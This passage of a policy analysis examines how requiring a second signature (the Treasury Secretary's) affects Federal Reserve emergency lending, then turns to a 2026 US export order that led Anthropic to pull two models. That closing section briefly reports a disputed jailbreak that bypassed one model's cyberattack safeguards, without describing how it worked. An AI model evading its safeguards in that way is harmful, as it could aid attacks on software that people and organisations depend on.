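Working in sequence does save effort. In the worked case, a second official who waited for the first would review only the 140 alarms the first wanted to act on, instead of all 1,000. A company that screens thousands of investments might value that saving. It matters much less in emergency lending, where proposals are rare and a lost day may be expensive. Section 13(3) requires the Secretary's approval before a program opens, but she need not wait for the Board's vote to start her review.

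Delay also makes a second signature harder to justify. Suppose the second review takes long enough to lose a tenth of the benefit of every justified action. The two officials act on 40.5 real dangers, so the delay does as much harm as missing about four more. The second signature also causes them to miss 4.5 real dangers outright, which brings the total harm to the equivalent of about 8.5 missed actions. It still prevents 85.5 wrongful actions, but it stops being worthwhile once a missed action is 10 times as harmful as a wrongful one, rather than 19 times.

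### How long approval took in March and April 2020

Other things besides the Secretary's approval can delay a program. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury must also work out its terms and set up any company that will hold the loans. If the program needs more money than the Treasury has available, they must also wait for Congress.

The formal approval of the commercial paper facility was fast. The Federal Reserve reported to Congress that the Board voted unanimously on March 17, 2020, to establish it, with the Secretary's approval. In the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin* (2020), issued the same day, Mnuchin said he had "just sent" chairman Jerome Powell a letter "confirming that I approve" the facility. The word "confirming" suggests that he may already have agreed, perhaps by telephone, and was putting his decision on record.

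The Board authorized the two corporate bond facilities on Sunday, March 22. The Federal Reserve (2020) again reported a unanimous vote and the Secretary's approval, and it announced both facilities the next day. On March 27, five days after the Secretary's approval, President Trump signed the CARES Act, which supplied the backstop money that the facilities needed to operate on the planned scale.

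The April programs are harder to date. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury announced the municipal facility, the Paycheck Protection Program facility and the first two Main Street facilities on April 9, thirteen days after the CARES Act became law. The Board had authorized them by April 28, according to a later report by the Federal Reserve (2020). Whatever time the Secretary took to agree probably overlapped with the work on the terms.

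| Program | When the Secretary approved it | Other sources of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper facility | March 17, 2020, the day of the Board's vote | None from Congress, because the Treasury already had the money |
| Corporate bond facilities | March 22, 2020, the day of the Board's vote | Congress supplied the backstop five days later |
| Municipal facility | By April 28, 2020 | The facility's main legal agreements followed 47 days after the announcement |

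Setting up the municipal facility clearly took longer than getting a signature. The New York Fed and the Treasury signed the main agreements on May 26, almost seven weeks after the announcement. The Federal Reserve would have needed much of that time to set up the company and the loan terms even if it had not required anyone's consent.

Some of the work on terms still came from having two institutions, because an arrangement in which the Treasury takes the first losses needs more negotiation than a loan from the Federal Reserve alone. But that delay arose because the Treasury was putting up money. A Secretary who approved a facility without offering a backstop would have had much less to negotiate.

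These dates put an upper limit on how long formal approval took, but they do not show when the Board first raised an idea with the Treasury. If officials discussed commercial paper for a week before March 17, the Secretary's doubts could have delayed the program by several days, even with a same-day approval. If discussions began that morning, getting his consent caused almost no delay.

### The weekend of March 12, 2023

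The Bank Term Funding Program gives a tighter limit on the delay, because the crisis that led to it developed over a single weekend. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, after a run by its depositors, and Signature Bank failed on Sunday. At 6:15 that evening the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the new program, which would lend to banks for up to a year. By then, about two days after the first failure, officials had designed the program, voted on it and obtained the Secretary's approval.

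Many banks held government bonds that had lost value when interest rates rose. The program valued those bonds at their face amount, so a bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for only $85. If the bank failed, the bond might not cover the loan. The bank would still owe the difference, and the Treasury pledged up to $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund as a backstop, which the Federal Reserve did not expect to need.

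The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support* (2023) records that the Board unanimously found the circumstances unusual and exigent and that the Secretary approved the program. It adds that the $25 billion backstop could be controversial, because Congress did not originally intend the fund for this purpose and had prohibited similar uses. The Treasury didn't have to ask Congress for the money, though, which removed one likely source of delay.

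Officials also completed a longer chain of approvals that weekend. To protect the uninsured depositors of both failed banks, they used the systemic risk exception, which requires action by the FDIC's board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Secretary. All three had acted by the Sunday announcement. Extra signatories need not add days if they are available and agree.

The Federal Reserve could also keep lending to banks while it prepared the program. Banks' borrowing from the discount window, which does not need the Secretary's approval, peaked at $152.9 billion on March 15. The new program had lent $64.4 billion by March 29. The discount window accepted a wider range of collateral but was less generous because it valued that collateral at market prices. Still, banks would have had a lender if the Secretary had taken another day. The delay would have been more dangerous for finance companies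 that could borrow only under Section 13(3).

### The House bill of 2015

In November 2015 the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, H.R. 3189, which would have required at least nine of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents to vote for any emergency lending (U.S. Congress, 2015). The Board would still have needed five governors' votes and the Treasury Secretary's approval.

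The bill would have kept the exception that lets as few as two governors act when their colleagues cannot be reached, but it would also have required those two to win the votes of nine Reserve Bank presidents. Congress created the exception for situations such as a disaster that cuts off most of the Board. It would have been of little use then, because the two remaining governors would have had to contact nine officials in cities across the country.

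The bill would also have given other agencies a veto over individual borrowers. Before a company could borrow, the Board and every federal banking regulator responsible for the company would have had to certify that it was not insolvent. The bill would have limited emergency lending to financial firms and set a high minimum interest rate.

Judged only by its error rates, the presidents' vote works well if each president is accurate, but a fairly small increase in their caution would make the group block about half of the necessary programs. If each president judged independently and acted on 90 percent of real dangers and 10 percent of false alarms, at least nine of the twelve would support action in about 97 percent of real dangers and almost never in a false alarm. If each president acted on only 70 percent of real dangers, nine or more would support action in just 49 percent of them.

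The presidents would not have been fully independent either. They work in the same system as the Board and see much of the same information, so in some crises they might all have hesitated together. The error rates also leave out the time needed to brief twelve people and collect nine votes.

Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, led the case for the bill. He opened the debate by warning that "this is not your father's Fed" (Congressional Record, 2015). He thought the 2010 reforms had failed to restrain emergency lending, and he worried about moral hazard, the tendency of firms to take more risk if they expect a rescue. In this view, making rescues harder to approve helps even when none is under review, because firms will borrow more carefully beforehand.

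The Congressional Research Service thought this concern could be overstated. Before 2008, nonbank firms had little reason to expect emergency loans, because the Federal Reserve had not made any to them since the 1930s. Former chairman Ben Bernanke compared restricting the lending power to closing the fire department to encourage fire safety, when officials could toughen the fire code instead.

Yellen (2015) opposed the bill in a letter to House leaders three days before it passed. She wrote that it would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". She objected to the restrictions on emergency lending as a whole and did not single out the presidents' vote. Most of the letter concerned monetary policy. The letter is therefore better evidence that the Federal Reserve valued its discretion than that nine more votes would have taken too long.

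The bill never became law. In February of that year, Powell, then a governor, had argued that Congress should let the Federal Reserve respond "flexibly and nimbly". He also said that the 2010 reforms, which included the requirement for Treasury approval, had struck a reasonable balance. This suggests that he did not see the existing second signature as a serious obstacle, though he had not yet had to obtain one in a panic.

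A Senate bill from the same year, the Bailout Prevention Act, used a confirmation rule instead. The Board could have opened a program that broke the bill's limits on eligible borrowers or interest rates if it notified Congress within three days. The program would then have ended unless Congress enacted a joint resolution authorizing it within thirty days of the notice. The Board could therefore have made the first loan without waiting for Congress, a delay that the Congressional Research Service thought could make a rescue slower and less credible. But borrowers and lenders would have had to guess whether the program would still exist a month later.

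### Why quick approvals prove little about disputes

In March 2020 and March 2023, the Treasury Secretaries could decide quickly because they had few questions left and the Treasury wanted the programs as much as the Federal Reserve did. In 2020 the staffs of the two institutions met regularly to work out the terms, so Secretary Mnuchin had already helped to shape a facility by the time he approved it. In 2023 the Secretary was Yellen, who had once led the Federal Reserve and had defended its emergency powers against the House bill.

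A reluctant Secretary might see the proposal only after the Board had finished it, ask her staff for a separate analysis and then demand a higher interest rate. Suppose the analysis takes two days and each round of bargaining takes another day. The Board could give in at once to save time, or hold out and hope that worsening markets would change her mind. The law sets no deadline, so the delay would depend on how much damage each side was willing to risk.

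The public dates also leave out programs that never reached a vote. Suppose the Board raises ten ideas with the Treasury over several years. The Secretary approves seven on the day of the vote and privately discourages the other three, so the Board drops them. The Secretary would have stopped three programs, some of which might have been necessary, but an outsider would see only seven same-day approvals and might conclude that the rule doesn't delay or block anything.

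Quick approval is also poor evidence that the second signature prevents mistakes. A Secretary may approve a program within an hour because her staff spent weeks testing it, or because she trusts the Board and barely reads the proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Secretary supported every loan the Federal Reserve made under Section 13(3) in 2008, so an approval rule that year would probably have stopped none of them. A signatory who catches errors has to refuse some proposals and will sometimes need time to decide.

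Mnuchin refused to extend several facilities in November 2020, but by then credit markets had recovered and few borrowers were using the facilities. His refusal therefore does not show how long a disputed approval would take during a panic.

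## Political leverage and the independence of the two signatories

Because the Federal Reserve needs the Treasury Secretary's consent for emergency lending, the Secretary can refuse, set conditions, or demand something unrelated in return. In November 2020, Steven Mnuchin openly refused to let five programs continue, and his caution about losses may already have led to stricter terms for some of them. His stated demands that month all concerned the programs, so the dispute isn't evidence that he sought anything unrelated. The Secretary also works for the President, so requiring both signatures restrains a President only if he cannot control the Board too.

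### The refusal of November 2020

On November 19, 2020, Mnuchin wrote to Jerome Powell about nine emergency programs. He asked to extend four of them by ninety days: those supporting commercial paper, securities dealers, money market funds and lenders to small businesses. He wanted the other five to end on December 31: the two for corporate bonds, TALF, and the programs for state and local governments and for Main Street businesses. He also asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused money from those five programs.

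Mnuchin gave a legal reason. The five programs used CARES Act money, and he believed Congress had meant the authority to make new loans or buy new assets with that money to expire at the end of the year. He said he had been personally involved in drafting the relevant part of the Act (U.S. Treasury, 2020). Returning the money would let Congress put $455 billion to other uses.

Bloomberg News' *Mnuchin asks Fed to return unused stimulus funds to Treasury* reports that the Federal Reserve objected the same day and said it would prefer to keep the full set of programs. A day later, in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, Powell (2020) agreed to return the unused money. He introduced Mnuchin's view of the legal limits on the Treasury with "You have indicated" and so did not adopt it himself. He also noted that the Exchange Stabilization Fund's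 other money could still back new facilities.

An analysis from the research institution Brookings accepts Mnuchin's argument that the Treasury could not make new commitments after December 31. But it argues that the deadline did not affect the Federal Reserve's own lending authority, and that the Treasury could have left its earlier investments in place. On this reading, the law did not require Mnuchin to withdraw anything, and he alone was responsible for the decision.

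His choices support him up to a point. He asked to extend four programs that used no CARES Act money and refused to extend the five that did, as someone applying his reading of the statute would do. But those five also included most of the riskier lending to companies and local governments, so a Secretary who just wanted the government to stop that lending would have made nearly the same choices. The timing is also suspicious, because President Trump had lost the election sixteen days earlier and the refusal mostly limited what the next administration could do.

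The Board had little room to resist, because under its own rule it could not renew the programs without the Secretary's approval. It had more say over the Treasury's capital. Under the municipal facility's agreements, for example, that capital could be returned early only if the New York Fed agreed. Powell could have bargained over the return but chose not to.

Refusing had few consequences at the time, since few companies and cities were borrowing. Roundtable Weekly, a real estate industry newsletter, reported that Main Street had made about 400 loans worth $3.7 billion by the end of October, out of a capacity of $600 billion. Mnuchin and Powell then appeared together before the Senate Banking Committee (*Senate Hearing 116-412*), where the chairman agreed with Mnuchin that the programs had been a success. Senators could question Mnuchin there because the CARES Act required both men to testify.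 Section 13(3) does not require a Secretary who refuses approval to testify.

Even critics of Mnuchin's decision can see merit in how he made it. He publicly gave a reason that opponents could check against the statute, and Congress had time to respond before the programs closed. But he could hardly have refused quietly, because the programs already had borrowers and published end dates.

### Conditions on the terms

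A condition concerns a term of the program itself, such as its interest rate or who may borrow. The Secretary's willingness to accept losses can affect both. Suppose a program makes 1,000 one-year loans of $1 million each, and 40 borrowers default after repaying half. The program loses $20 million, or 2 percent of what it lent. A Secretary willing to accept that loss can leave the interest rate alone, but one who insists on breaking even must add about two percentage points to every borrower's rate. The higher rate also drives away the safest borrowers, who can get credit elsewhere, leaving a riskier group than expected.

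In April 2020 Mnuchin publicly indicated that he aimed to get the Treasury's money back, but in May he told the Senate Banking Committee that he expected some losses. The Treasury and the Fed then eased the terms of several programs, lengthening Main Street loans and admitting smaller cities to the municipal facility. They could have done this because Mnuchin had become more tolerant of losses, or because they saw that hardly anyone had applied.

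The Main Street Lending Program is the best place to look for the effect of the Treasury's caution. Large companies could sell bonds again once the market recovered, so their failure to use the bond facilities is weak evidence that the terms deterred them. A restaurant chain with forty branches cannot sell bonds in any market. If it needed a loan and still did not use Main Street, the terms are a more plausible reason.

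The timing of the lending complicates this. Main Street had lent $3.7 billion by late October and $16.5 billion when it closed in January, so more than three-quarters of the lending came in roughly the last ten weeks. The Federal Reserve had just cut the minimum loan to $100,000, but the roughly 1,400 loans made after October averaged about $9 million, far above even the old minimum. The most obvious change was the deadline. Borrowers and banks that had been holding off apparently decided that the terms were acceptable, or at least better than nothing.

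Other causes of the slow start had little to do with Mnuchin. Banks had to process each loan and keep 5 percent of it, and a bank with a very good customer might have preferred to keep the whole loan. The Federal Reserve also had its own reasons for wanting above-normal interest rates. The $600 billion was a ceiling, so unused capacity does not by itself mean that $580 billion of worthwhile loans went unmade.

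The Treasury's caution probably kept some risky borrowers out of Main Street, but it is a poor explanation for most of the unused capacity in the other programs. The caution is also hard to call an abuse, since the Treasury was taking the first losses.

### Trading consent for something else

Suppose the Board wants to open a facility for finance companies on Monday morning. The Secretary has no objection, but on Sunday night he mentions that he would find it easier to sign if the Board dropped a bank capital rule that the White House dislikes. The capital rule has no bearing on whether the finance companies will repay. He is using his control over one decision to influence another on which Congress gave him no vote.

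Demanding an unrelated concession in return for approval does more damage than setting a strict condition on the loans. A higher interest rate makes the facility more expensive but leaves it recognizably the same policy. If the Board gives up the capital rule to win approval, however, it lets the Secretary influence powers that Congress deliberately kept from the Secretary, and the finance companies gain nothing from that concession. The Secretary can also demand more as a panic worsens, because the Board then has more reason to give in.

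Mnuchin's demand in 2020 was different because he wanted money back from programs he was declining to extend, and he gave reasons connected to those programs. But even if there had been a trade, it probably would not appear in the public letters from that dispute, because the Secretary does not have to write it down or even say it aloud. He can delay his answer and let the governors work out what he wants.

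A duty to explain would make it somewhat harder for the Secretary to trade his approval for concessions. If he had to publish his reasons within a week, as the Board must already do for its own decision, he would need a defensible reason for every delay and condition, though he could still invent one. A deadline would also help, because such a trade depends on the other side running out of time first.

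The Board also has leverage over the Treasury, because it controls things the Treasury may want, including some kinds of lending to foreign governments, and could offer them in return for a signature. The two institutions might then agree easily and often, and an outsider would mistake this for cooperation even though each had approved something it thought unwise.

### The case for political consent

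Such bargains are a risk, but there is a good argument for requiring the Secretary's agreement. Choosing which businesses to lend to resembles public spending, and nobody can vote out the governors who make the choice. In a panic, Congress may not have time to appropriate money. The Secretary's consent is a quick substitute because an official who answers to an elected President takes responsibility for the choice before the money goes out.

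Kevin Warsh, who became the Federal Reserve's chairman in May 2026, accepts a version of this argument. At his confirmation hearing he said that the central bank's independence in setting interest rates did not fully extend to its broader operations, according to Zawya's *World awaits new Fed Chair's vision on independence*. He thought the Federal Reserve needed to work closely with the administration and Congress on matters outside monetary policy, particularly international finance. His remarks led several foreign central bankers to fear that the Federal Reserve might be slower to supply dollars in the next crisis.

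The argument works best if voters can respond to what the Secretary does. In November 2020 they could not, because they had already voted. Even before an election, someone who dislikes a lending program but likes the President's foreign policy has only one vote to express both opinions. The Secretary's consent is therefore a fairly weak form of democratic control, though more than the Board can offer alone.

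The partnership itself could also weaken the Federal Reserve's independence. Officials who design programs together share the credit and the blame, and a central bank that expects to need the Treasury Secretary's signature again has a reason to stay on good terms with him. That could affect decisions in which he is supposed to have no part. In its ruling on Governor Lisa Cook, the Supreme Court held that both actual independence and its "appearance" matter to the Federal Reserve's design. If investors think the Board is trading favors with the Treasury, they may doubt its promises about inflation even if the suspicion is false.

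### Warsh and Bessent in 2026

The pressure on Warsh began before he took office. In February a senator asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to promise that the administration would not sue or investigate Warsh if he failed to cut interest rates. Bessent answered that this was "up to the president", according to ABC News' *Bessent spars with Warren in second day of contentious Capitol Hill hearings* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Warsh Pledges Independence But Dodges Questions on Rates* (2026) reports that at his hearing in April, Warsh repeatedly pledged to act independently and denied that he would be the President's "sock puppet".

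In his first testimony to Congress as chairman, on July 14, Warsh criticized past bailouts but did not rule out future intervention (Williams, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*, 2026). Representative Brad Sherman pressed him on stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and pointed out that the Federal Reserve had supported money market funds in the last crisis. Warsh replied that the central bank did not want to be in the bailout business, but he twice declined to promise that it would not rescue an issuer facing a run (*Warsh Twice Declines To Rule Out Fed Support*, 2026).

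Warsh's caution also leaves open whether Treasury Secretary Bessent would have a say. A broad facility for stablecoin issuers under Section 13(3) would need Bessent's approval, but if the issuers held enough US government debt, the Federal Reserve could lend to them against it under Section 13(13) without asking him. Had Warsh made a promise to Congress, it would not have legally restricted lending under either section.

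A sharper test came in August. On July 31 the Treasury bought yen to support the Japanese currency. On August 2 Bessent posted on X that the Federal Reserve should enlarge the repo facility through which foreign central banks borrow dollars against US government debt. The facility limited each borrower to $60 billion, about 5 percent of the roughly $1.1 trillion of that debt Japan held at the end of May. On August 3 Japan announced that it planned to use the facility to finance further intervention.

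Bessent had a domestic reason for wanting a higher limit. A government defending its currency usually sells its reserves, and Japan's are mostly US government bonds. Hindustan Times' *Why Bessent Is Leaning on the Fed* explains that heavy sales would have pushed up American borrowing costs when the yield on the thirty-year bond was already at its highest since 2007. Bessent defended the request on August 4 by saying that the bond market had grown since the facility opened, according to Reuters' *US Treasury’s Bessent* (2026). That growth is a fair reason to raise a limit fixed in dollars, but it would better justify a gradual increase than one requested during a currency intervention.

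Bessent could not order the change, because it needed the agreement of at least some members of the committee that sets interest rates, on which he has no vote. Derek Tang, an economist quoted in the Hindustan Times article, thought it odd that he had asked in public, which could be a way to put pressure on the rest of the committee. The kinder interpretation is that Bessent was talking to currency traders, who might hesitate to bet against the yen if they thought Japan could soon borrow more.

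*The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) argues that the Federal Reserve should refuse to raise the limit on FIMA borrowing. A higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control of the Fed's balance sheet, because that government decides when to borrow and how much, and it would do so in the least visible way available. Bessent could instead have raised dollars by selling Treasury bills and spending the proceeds through the Exchange Stabilization Fund, but the Treasury would then have had to show the cost as its own.

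This request shows how a trade could arise, though nothing about it makes it one. If a panic had broken out among finance companies that week, the Board would have needed Bessent's signature while he was waiting for an answer about Japan. The governors would have seen the connection even if he had not mentioned it.

The administration used the fund that supplies the backstops to give Argentina a $20 billion line of credit ahead of elections in 2025. The letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee calls that decision "politically driven". The Treasury acted on its own authority and did not need the Board's approval. But if the same fund backs a Federal Reserve facility, the Board becomes a partner in how the administration uses it.

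Warsh has shown some independence from the administration. By late August he and Bessent appeared to disagree about how far officials should interfere in bond markets, according to Khaleej Times' *Bessent, Warsh diverge on who should set the price of money* (2026). Bessent had promised to at least double the Treasury's purchases of its own longer-dated bonds, while Warsh wanted to keep the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases for genuine breakdowns in the market. In September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, although Trump wanted them lower. CNA reports that the New York Fed made its July inquiries about the yen's price solely on the Treasury's behalf, and that the Federal Reserve did not intervene in currency markets on its own account that quarter.

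This is better evidence of independence over interest rates than over emergency lending. Warsh has said that he regards the two differently, and he has not yet faced a panic in which he wanted a lending facility and the Secretary refused to approve it. In 2020, Mnuchin wanted to stop lending that the Federal Reserve wanted to continue. Those positions could now be reversed, because Bessent seems readier to intervene than Warsh is. An approval rule gives a Secretary in that position very little power, because he cannot approve a program the Board has not proposed.

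### Who can remove the signatories

The President can fire Bessent at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court extended the same rule to officials whom Congress had tried to protect. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, although he needed a reason to do so under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court overruled that precedent 6–3. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), the heads of agencies that exercise executive power must now be accountable to the President, so Congress cannot protect them from removal.

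*Trump v. Cook* exempted the Federal Reserve because of its history. The first Congress set up a national bank outside the President's control in 1791, and the majority regarded the Federal Reserve as its descendant. The majority ruled that a governor's alleged misconduct must truly suggest unfitness for the office and cannot be a pretext for finding a "more congenial" replacement. A court may also keep a governor in office while she challenges her dismissal. Otherwise, a President could remove a governor unlawfully and benefit for years while the lawsuit went on.

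Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) observes that Trump and later presidents can still fire Fed governors if they establish cause more carefully than he did. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that its decision did not stop him from trying again. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could also repeal the "for cause" requirement.

Trump did try again to remove Cook. The White House committee considering her case consists of Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for Labor Secretary. Cook's lawyers welcomed the chance to clear her name in October, but by November, the Associated Press reported, they were calling the committee a façade for a decision already made. The Court had required an explanation of the evidence, a way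 to respond and a deadline. Those requirements don't guarantee a neutral panel, so Cook's main protection is review of the result by a judge.

Removing one governor would not give a President control of the Board, but it would change the voting on an emergency program. Because a program normally needs five votes, three governors can block it when all seven seats are filled, and two can when one seat is empty. A vacancy therefore helps a President who wants to prevent lending, while one who wants to force a program through must fill the seat with an ally and find four more votes. One term ends every two years, so a President would ordinarily make two appointments in a four-year term, though governors often leave early.

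The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* quotes an analyst who thought Trump blamed a hostile Board for the Federal Reserve's tougher line on inflation. If so, the dispute began over interest rates rather than emergency lending. That makes little difference to the lending power, because the same seven Board members vote on its use.

Legal protection from dismissal also doesn't stop a governor from fearing a lawsuit or a criminal investigation over a vote, and Bessent declined to rule out either for Warsh. The Court raised a similar concern when it warned that a governor who knew she could be fired for any past misstep would have that in mind when she voted.

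### One President behind both signatures

The Secretary's signature under Section 13(3) lets the elected government stop a Board that wants to lend too freely, while the Board's keeps the President from using the central bank's money to help his friends. A President facing an election might want a lending facility for shipyards in a few closely contested states. He could tell the Secretary to approve it and, if she refused, dismiss her and have an acting Secretary sign. But he would still need five governors to vote for it, and he cannot lawfully fire them for voting no.

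If the President could command or remove both signatories, requiring two signatures might still catch an honest mistake, but it would do little to stop him from acting in bad faith.

Adding more officials does not necessarily satisfy this condition. The systemic risk exception for failed banks adds the FDIC's board to the two signatories required by Section 13(3), but after *Slaughter* the President can probably remove the FDIC's leaders at will. Only the Federal Reserve has much protection from removal, so requiring the FDIC's approval as well does not make the decision more independent of the President.

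The same problem would affect an American law on AI halts. The head of an AI agency who could order a company to stop training a system would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the President could dismiss that person at will. If the second signatory were a cabinet secretary, the President could dismiss both. Congress could not safely avoid this problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court cautioned that it was not approving new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that were "attenuated from monetary policy", and halting an AI system is far removed from monetary policy. Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices who wrote separately saw open questions even about how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors are protected from dismissal at will.

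An independent signatory restrains a President who wants to act, but not one who wants to block action. Under Section 13(3), the President can stop any new lending facility by telling the Treasury Secretary not to sign, however many governors vote for it. To prevent such a veto, the law would have to let the independent signatory act alone, at least for a time, or give the decision to a third official when the President's appointee refuses.

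## Who can order an AI halt, and whose agreement is needed

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours. According to his department, he needed no other office's consent. The European Commission also already has the power to restrict AI models, and no other body can veto its use of that power.

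The American proposals made since June would divide the decision differently. A House bill would have the Homeland Security Secretary consult two other officials. A draft by Anthropic would require a judge's approval. California's recommendations would let state officials act at once and leave the company to challenge them in court. None uses confirmation, under which an order lapses unless a second office consents.

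### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The models are skilled at finding software flaws, which helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Anthropic meant Mythos 5 for governments and selected companies, and gave the public Fable 5, which had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with unnamed officials. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House he was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said it was answering the administration's request for feedback. The next morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief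 of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross met with other officials to discuss the model. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was too specific to justify a withdrawal.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It only required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access the models, so it was not formally a halt order. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

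Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He explained that such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick could therefore impose the restriction alone, but those three departments review export license applications and would have had a part in the decision if Anthropic had applied for one.

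Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress doubted that the process could be so short. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that export control law sets out for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. Kessler confirmed in testimony that there had been no interagency review, so the order's legality depends partly on whether the law allowed the department to skip it.

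In practice, Lutnick did not decide in isolation. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent was the administration's point of contact for Amazon's concerns, even though he does not directly oversee AI testing. His informal influence resembled Henry Paulson's over emergency lending in 2008. If Bessent had objected on June 12, Lutnick might well have held back, but the law would not have required him to.

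These conversations were a weaker check than one would expect from the number of participants. The President could dismiss all the officials, and they relied largely on the same report from Amazon. The National Security Agency may have added an expert check on the facts by testing that report carefully, but it had no legal power to stop the letter.

### The reasons for the order and the missing standard

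Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a statute that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to foreign nationals of every country.

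The letter gave no details of the danger, but officials and their allies did elsewhere. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

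Both descriptions of the jailbreak could be accurate. A technique that finds three old flaws in one program may find a serious new one in another, so a harmless demonstration does not prove the technique is harmless. But if other models on the market could do the same work, withdrawing Fable would have removed little of the danger. The government has not published evidence that would show whether the halt was wrongful.

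It is also disputed whether export control law reaches this far. Fable's users send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as releasing the model's technology. The department could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order struck down.

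Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to accept the legal authority, calling it plausible. He objected mainly that no standard governed its use, and described the order as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

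He wrote this on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, but the text supports his claim. "Unacceptable risk" is a standard of sorts, but Lutnick did not say what military use he feared or how strong a jailbreak must be to make the risk unacceptable. Another developer could not have told from the letter whether its own model would be next.

Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses frontier models. His testimony does not establish whether the center had tested this particular jailbreak before Lutnick signed. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also presented the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. This is an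 odd defense against Rozenshtein's criticism, because it concedes that the order came before any such standards.

IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports a different justification from a senior White House official, who said the controls were "a last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. The calls with Amodei support the claim that officials asked first, but they gave him only an afternoon to respond.

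The administration's earlier conduct made its motives easier to suspect. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and the Defense Department had barred military contractors from doing business with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills. But officials had first sought a voluntary withdrawal, and the administration lifted the order within three weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if it were bent on punishment.

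### How the order ended

The Commerce Department's restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 were to remain until the department revised or rescinded them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. They had no expiry date, so no one had to renew them. A Federal Reserve emergency lending program, by comparison, needs the Treasury Secretary's renewed approval to continue past its first year.

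Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. He let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but left Fable 5 restricted. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote, in a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He reserved the right to change the requirements again. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the requirements, he removed them for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

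The June 26 letter noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models but gave no further detail, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A former administration official had warned in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the controls would be hard to remove if the company kept dismissing the government's concerns.

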